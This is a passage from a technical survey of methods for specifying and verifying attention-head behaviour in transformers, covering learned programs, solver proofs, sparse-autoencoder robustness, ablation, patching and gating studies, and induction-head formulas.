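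The code also shows that the "previous-token" label is inaccurate at position 9 (counting from 0), where the head reads position 0. This does no harm, because sequences have at most ten tokens, so position 9 can only be the last, and the second head needs the preceding token only for earlier digits. It could therefore be possible to prove that the model answers correctly, even though it is impossible to prove that the head always reads the previous token.

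The constraints can greatly reduce accuracy. On short inputs, the programs exceeded 99% on five of seven algorithmic tasks but reached only 75.7% on ranking tokens by frequency. In the hardest setting with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, they scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers. Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to training, since they could write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks that the models failed to learn. On recognising names in news sentences, however, the best program outperformed a standard transformer, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 compared with 70.5.

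These percentages count individual output tokens. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained such models and counted complete answers. Their best baseline program for ranking by frequency got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of answers. Sharpening the choices can also destroy a good solution. One model for addition got 90.5% of answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2%.

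They also used the solver Z3 to look for errors within fixed input lengths. One program, whose task is to count how often each token occurs in the input, made no errors on its test sample, but the solver found that it fails on seven copies of the token 4. Its attention head correctly counts seven, but the training data never contained the answer 7, so the program cannot output it and returns 6. A specification of the head's count would be true for this input even though the program's answer is wrong.

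Another model with the same configuration failed on 42 of the 335,922 inputs with one to seven tokens. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained models passed on all 335,922 inputs.

That result came from running the models. For a related counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven, including a start symbol, and did not finish length eight within eight hours. Length eight has only 279,936 possible inputs, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all of them. Readable code can still require a long explanation. Their programs for frequency ranking have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned attention and MLP components, and the researchers could explain individual errors but not the whole algorithm.

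Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs without starting from a trained network. They translate programs in C-RASP, the counting language mentioned earlier, into Lustre, which already has efficient verification tools. They also learn C-RASP programs from examples. A proof about such a program applies to a transformer only if someone also shows that the transformer computes the same function.

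### Bounds on the features used in descriptions

Many descriptions of heads, including the skip-gram rules for GPT-2's heads, refer to features from sparse autoencoders. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine whether such features accurately represent the model. They also study transcoders, which imitate an MLP. They leave out attention because they consider it directly interpretable from its weights, although the negative name movers show that a head's pattern does not determine its effect.

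Their main definition sets a limit δ on the error. A transcoder TC is δ-equivalent to an MLP on a set of vectors 𝓗 if

$$|\mathrm{MLP}(h)_m - \mathrm{TC}(h)_m| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H} \text{ and every coordinate } m$$

For an autoencoder, the vector h itself takes the place of MLP(h). Ladner and Althoff's algorithm passes a box of vectors through both networks at once. It replaces each curved function with a straight line and an error interval wide enough to contain the curve. They prove that when the algorithm confirms a value of δ, the inequality holds for every vector in the box. The algorithm may fail to confirm a true bound, because the approximation may be too loose.

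Ladner and Althoff represent paraphrases of a sentence with a separate box at each layer, built from vectors that paraphrases produced there. Their main assumption, which they do not prove, is that every paraphrase in the original set stays inside these boxes as it passes through the model. A proof would require bounds on the attention layers, which can be computed but are often too loose to be useful. For the autoencoder in GPT-2's layer 6, the boxes Ladner and Althoff can handle are about five times too small to link the layers into one proof.

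They first attack the features, comparing GPT-2's 20 most active autoencoder features before and after each attack. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, or eight or nine shared features. A full rephrasing reduced it to 0.05, or about two. Transcoders in GPT-2 were more stable, with overlaps of 0.70 after the synonym replacement and 0.38 after the rephrasing.

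The paper's opening example is less direct evidence about real text. The example is a request about how to "culture a sample", in which "someone" can become "somebody", and features about biology disappear. But Ladner and Althoff found this case by searching the space between the vectors of several paraphrases, and they do not show that any actual sentence produces the resulting vector.

The proofs give an upper bound on the worst-case error, and attacks give a lower bound. In GPT-2's layer 1, the proofs certify a δ below 1 for the autoencoder, though the model's own vectors change by similar amounts under the same perturbations. Both bounds rise in later layers, so loose proofs alone don't explain the larger errors there. The critique of current features rests mainly on the attacks, since the theorem shows only that the verifier's upper bounds are valid.

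Training an autoencoder to suit the verifier lowered its certified error in layer 6 by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features to 13.9. However, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. A small δ does not justify treating a feature as a stable atom in a rule about a head, because the strongest features can change even when the reconstructed vector is accurate.

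## How empirical studies of attention heads compare

Most of what researchers know about attention heads comes from studies that use no formal language. In these studies, researchers look at where a head attends, remove heads or alter their outputs, and describe the results in ordinary words. They have studied larger models this way than with formal methods, and have found behaviour that nobody had thought to specify. Their findings can also be used to test formulas, because a correct specification of a well-studied head should agree with them.

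### Reading attention patterns

The simplest method is to see where a head attends on text built to reveal one behaviour. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scores heads for induction by giving a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. The score is the head's attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first copy, averaged over 1,000 such sequences.

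Olsson and colleagues used a similar score in 2022 to follow 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, these models became much better at using context, as measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, at which point the models gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token.

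Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to test whether induction causes models to use context better or only coincides with it. They let each key mix in the key of the previous token, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then improved at using context, which they otherwise barely do, and deeper models improved earlier in training.

### Removing heads

Olsson and colleagues consider ablation their strongest evidence. They removed heads one at a time at many points in training, running more than 50,000 ablations in all. In small models without MLPs, almost all the benefit from context came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, they considered the evidence for such a large role only suggestive, and they ran no ablations on their largest models.

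In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average. They measured few-shot accuracy, meaning how often a model answers correctly after ten worked examples in the prompt, on 19 tasks with 100 prompts each.

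At first, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. But some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Earlier ablations, including Bansal and colleagues' study of a 66-billion-parameter model, had not controlled for this overlap.

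The choice of measure matters even more. Removing induction heads did more damage on the 2022 loss measure than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. The 2025 result therefore leaves much of the 2022 evidence intact but limits what that evidence shows about few-shot learning.

The importance of induction heads also depends on the task and the architecture. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting all induction heads to zero in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters made their accuracy on synthetic token sequences fall to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that models that gain layers during training, or that apply the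 same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than a standard model does. Even in these models, removing function-vector heads hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does.

Ablation removes a head's contribution. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, sets the head's output to zero and leaves the queries, keys and softmax unchanged. A drop in performance would show that the model uses the head, but not which feature of the attention pattern is responsible.

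### Patching outputs

Patching uses the same kind of swap as the interchange interventions described earlier, but researchers often do it without a complete program in mind. For example, to identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt first average a head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer shows what the task is. Finally, they insert the average output into the run on the shuffled prompt and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

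In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score included none of the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. Yet in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This may be because many function-vector heads start out as strong induction heads and lose that behaviour as their function-vector scores rise, as checkpoints of the Pythia models show. The reverse never happened in those checkpoints.

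This discovery could not have come directly from an attention formula, because the score depends only on the effects of a head's output. According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), researchers have also used patching to find name movers, heads that suppress copying, successor heads and heads that retrieve information from long contexts.

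### Learning a gate for every head

Patching requires an idea of what to look for, whereas *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) needs only a dataset for the task. It freezes the model, multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trains the gates to make the correct text more likely. It fits the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A gate that stays near 1 both times marks a helpful head, and one that stays near 0 both times marks a harmful head. If the gate ends near 1 in the first fit and near 0 in the second, the head is irrelevant to the task.

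One study tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each model and task. About 63% of heads were irrelevant to a syntax task and 65% to a common-sense task. On mathematics, 39% were irrelevant and 53% helped.

The heads' roles varied from seed to seed. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. On the syntax task, 72.8% of heads in the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model helped in at least one run, but only 0.7% helped in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that can each do the task, so a head's role depends on which others are active. A specification of a head's effect would therefore need to state what the other heads are doing. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the gates show which heads matter but not what they compute, so the gates cannot supply the rest of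 the specification.

Heads that patching identified also tended to score high for helpfulness under gating. This agreement is useful because gating, unlike patching, does not start from a hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders on head outputs

Researchers have also inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders. For each layer, they trained one autoencoder on the concatenated outputs of that layer's 12 heads. Each feature's direction splits into 12 pieces, one per head, and the length of a piece indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. For each head, an annotator looked for a common theme among the ten features with the longest pieces.

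All ten features were related in only 14 heads. The researchers conclude that more than 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. They checked one case, head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from 0), whose features concerned both copying numbers and completing web addresses. When they set each head in the layer to zero in turn, head 10.2 stood out on synthetic tests of both tasks.

Ten features are a small sample, and the length of a piece is an imperfect measure of a head's contribution. A head that appears to have one job may have others that the survey missed. But if the estimate is roughly right, a single rule will be incomplete for most heads. A fuller specification would join several rules with "or", each with its own query condition. A score on ordinary text would mostly reflect the head's most common job.

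### Do attention weights explain behaviour?

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions began before most of this work. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) summarizes it. Early studies treated the most-attended tokens as the reasons for a model's prediction. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could give the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that highly attended tokens were often unimportant. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights a model has learned could still help explain its predictions, even if alternative weights exist. Researchers came to distinguish plausibility, whether an explanation makes sense to people, from faithfulness, whether it reflects what the model does.

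Alternative weights are so common because a head can have more weights than output coordinates. In GPT-2 small, a head's output before the final projection has 64 coordinates, but at the last token of a 200-token text the head has 200 weights. Keeping the output the same and the sum of the weights at 1 imposes 65 linear equations, which leaves at least 135 independent ways to change the weights. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions gives another valid row of weights with exactly the same output.

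The original studies mostly concerned classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the question to language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. It first checks that an intervention moves attention (by 16–24% of the total weight), then tests whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could mean that the intervention had failed to move attention.

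A specification of an attention pattern makes a claim only about the weights, so its truth doesn't depend on this dispute, which is about what follows from the specification. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces heads back to the training examples that produced them. In that work, a score based only on the induction pattern worked less well than one that also included what the head writes. Hayes and colleagues address the same limitation with the replacement experiments described earlier.

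A specification that fails a causal test may still help predict what a model will do. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares many models trained on the same task, such as classifying strings of brackets. Attention patterns that track violations of the rules predict which models will generalise hierarchically to new kinds of input, even where causal analysis suggests that these patterns suppress such generalisation.

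### Testing the induction formula

The temporal formula for an induction head is (¬Y*e*) S (Y*e* ∧ *v*), where *e* marks tokens identical to the current one and *v* marks the position the head reads. Several well-studied heads pass the usual test on repeated random tokens but violate one of the formula's clauses on other text.

Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a model with 13 billion parameters that scores 0.85 for the induction pattern on random tokens. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, this head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the word the model must write next. The atom *e* is too narrow for this behavior because the matching words differ between languages. Replacing it with "means the same as the current token" repairs only part of the formula. For example, if "chat noir" came earlier and the model has just written "black",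 it must now write "cat". The corresponding word, "chat", comes before "noir" rather than after it, so Y picks out the wrong position. An atom for "translation of the next word" would fix this, but it would contain most of what the formula was supposed to explain.

The formula for a second head in the same model is easier to repair. The head's input is a series of short lines such as "January bird" and "grey bird", each followed by a number for the type of line. At "January bird", the head mostly attends to "April fish", another month followed by an animal, rather than to "grey bird". A formula with atoms for months, colours and animals can express this rule. Across similar problems, the head puts about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, so the formula would describe where most of the attention goes but miss about a third of it.

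GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that need different key conditions. Head 5.5 responds when one token matches, while head 5.1 mostly responds only when at least two match. In the string X A B Z A C X A, the last A has earlier copies at positions 2 and 5. The one-token formula predicts attention to the C, which follows the nearest copy. A two-token rule predicts attention to the B, because the A before it is the only earlier copy that also follows an X.

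Researchers inspecting GPT-2's heads noticed this difference in the autoencoder features and then tested it separately. They took long matches from ordinary text and altered them so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at about 0.45. The two-token key condition from the discussion of causal scrubbing, Y*e* ∧ YY*e′*, corrects the formula for head 5.1. It still doesn't capture that both heads respond more strongly as the match gets longer.

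Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times. Head 1 attended most to the most recent repetition, head 6 attended most to the first, and head 4 spread its attention roughly evenly over all of them. The tie-break fails here, but choosing a different one for each head fixes this. Head 7 also attended to tokens around the earlier copies. The formula P(*e* ∧ Y*v*) adds the token just before a copy, and P(*e* ∧ *v*) adds the copy itself.

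Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the third repetition, so that its tokens no longer predicted what came next. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. The original formula cannot explain this, because the scrambled phrase still contains copies of the current token. Matching on two tokens would explain the drop, since scrambling breaks up most pairs of neighbouring tokens.

Their last experiment is harder to capture. They scrambled the phrase in three ways and presented each version three times in mixed order. During the first three phrases, head 7 spread its attention over all the versions. Later it attended mainly to earlier copies of the current version. A two-token rule would have favoured the matching version as soon as that version appeared a second time.

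Past temporal logic can still describe the change. If each token occurs once per phrase, P(*e* ∧ P(*e* ∧ P*e*)) becomes true in the fourth phrase, because it requires three earlier copies of the current token. The specification could use a one-token match before that point and a two-token match afterwards. But this rule would be fitted to one example, and it would make the head switch after three copies in any text. Saanum and Schulz suggest instead that the head adapts to which contexts have been informative. If so, the switch should come at different points in different texts. They show patterns from only a few prompts and do not ablate these heads, so their results are stronger evidence against a universal induction formula than for any particular replacement.

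### A head that avoids its own token

A researcher described head 1.5 of GPT-2 small in three rules, without a formal language, after examining its attention patterns on hundreds of sequences. A token attends to other tokens of the same semantic class, so "cat" attends to "dog". It does not attend to itself or to other copies of itself. If the text contains no other member of its class, it attends to the beginning-of-text marker.

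Let *c* mark tokens of the same class as the current one, and let *e* mark its copies, including variants such as "red" and "RED". A simple formula for the first rule, P(*v* ∧ *c*), fails because every copy of a word belongs to the same class as the word. Adding ¬*e* to the key condition repairs this. The complete specification, with the default for a token that has no match, is

$$\mathbf{P}(v \wedge c \wedge \neg e)\ \vee\ \big(\neg\mathbf{P}(c \wedge \neg e) \wedge \mathbf{P}(v \wedge \neg\mathbf{P}\top)\big)$$

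for every position after the first. The researcher built prompts by shuffling words from several classes and marked where each token should attend. The score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the weight on the expected positions. It is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 0.69 if *p* is 0.5. No other head in the model scored nearly as well.

The next step was to find which earlier components the head depends on. Replacing the position embeddings or the attention output of layer 0 with averages barely changed the score. Only the token embeddings and the MLP in layer 0 mattered. Adding these two contributions gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed vector x. The head's query and key matrices combine into a single matrix W that scores any pair of tokens. The highest-scoring tokens for "red" were words such as "green", "blue" and "yellow", and none was a variant of "red".

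The symmetric part of W reproduces this behaviour by itself. Its score for two tokens is a sum over directions $p_i$, each with a strength $\lambda_i$, called an eigenvalue:

$$x\,W_{\text{sym}}\,y^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x)(p_i \cdot y)$$

A negative eigenvalue lowers the score between two tokens that point the same way along its eigenvector. Suppose one direction separates animals from colours and has an eigenvalue of 1, and another separates individual words and has an eigenvalue of −1. Let "cat" be (2, 1), "dog" (2, −1) and "red" (0, 1). With "cat" as the query, "dog" scores 4 + 1 = 5, "cat" scores 4 − 1 = 3, and "red" scores 0 − 1 = −1, so the head attends most to a different word from the same class.

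Of the 64 eigenvalues the researcher computed, 33 were negative. That count is weak evidence, because about half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix are negative too. The intervention is better evidence, because multiplying the negative eigenvalues by 0 or −0.5 made tokens attend to themselves more, while attention within each class remained. In the invented example, multiplying by −0.5 gives "cat" a score of 4.5 and "dog" a score of 3.5.

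Neither the repaired formula nor the three rules specify how the head divides its weight among several members of a class. The scores vary continuously and peak for vectors that are very similar but not identical, at a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Class membership is therefore a simplification that works best on the hand-picked words in the test. It still fits better than the autoencoder survey's description of the same head, "succession or pairs", because "Monday" attends to "Friday" as well as to "Tuesday".

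This head would also be a good candidate for a proof. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, few enough to score exhaustively, and the score-gap inequality could turn those scores into guaranteed attention weights. But the proof would need worst-case limits on the inputs from layer 0's attention and the position embeddings, and the study showed only that replacing them with averages had little effect. The study also did not establish what the head writes or whether later layers use it.

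### Formal and empirical methods side by side

Researchers found the head that avoids its own token, the long-match induction head and the function-vector heads by observing and altering models. A search limited to formulas about repeated tokens would have missed most of what they found. But precise formulas can distinguish heads that share a verbal description. "Attends to the token after an earlier copy" fits Qwen's heads 1, 4 and 6 equally well, but their formulas give different predictions once a phrase occurs three times.

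| Method | What it claims | Inputs | What would refute it | Largest model in these studies | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | | | | | |
| Equivalence theorems | A class of idealised transformers matches a logic | All strings | An error in the proof | No trained model | Trained heads violate the assumptions |
| Fitted programs | A program predicts a head's attention pattern | Sampled stories | Low overlap, or much worse predictions after replacement | Llama-3B | Attention to the first token dominates the score |
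| Extracted rules | Certain pairs of input features activate an output feature | Sampled texts | A matching pair while the feature is inactive | GPT-2 small | The rules omit exceptions |
| Interchange interventions | The network uses a program's variables | Sampled pairs of inputs | A swap that gives the wrong output | Llama-3.1-8B | The search finds variables that the network does not use |
| Proofs by solver or enumeration | A property holds without exception | Every input in a stated set | One counterexample | Modified model the size of GPT-2 small | The proof covers a replacement for the original head |
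| **Empirical** | | | | | |
| Reading patterns | A head attends to a certain kind of position | Chosen prompts | Prompts on which it attends elsewhere | 13 billion parameters | The pattern may not affect the output |
| Ablation | A model needs certain heads for a task | Sampled prompts | Removing random heads does as much damage | 66 billion parameters | Different types of head overlap or compensate for each other |
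| Patching | A head's output carries particular information | Prompts and corrupted versions of them | Inserting the output does not restore the answer | Llama 2 7B | It misses heads whose work others duplicate |
| Learned gates | A head helps, interferes or is irrelevant | A dataset for one task | Ablation has a different effect | Llama-3.1-8B | Roles change between runs |
| Autoencoders on head outputs | A head writes certain features | Texts that activate the features | Ablating the head does not affect the predicted task | GPT-2 small | The strongest features hide other jobs |
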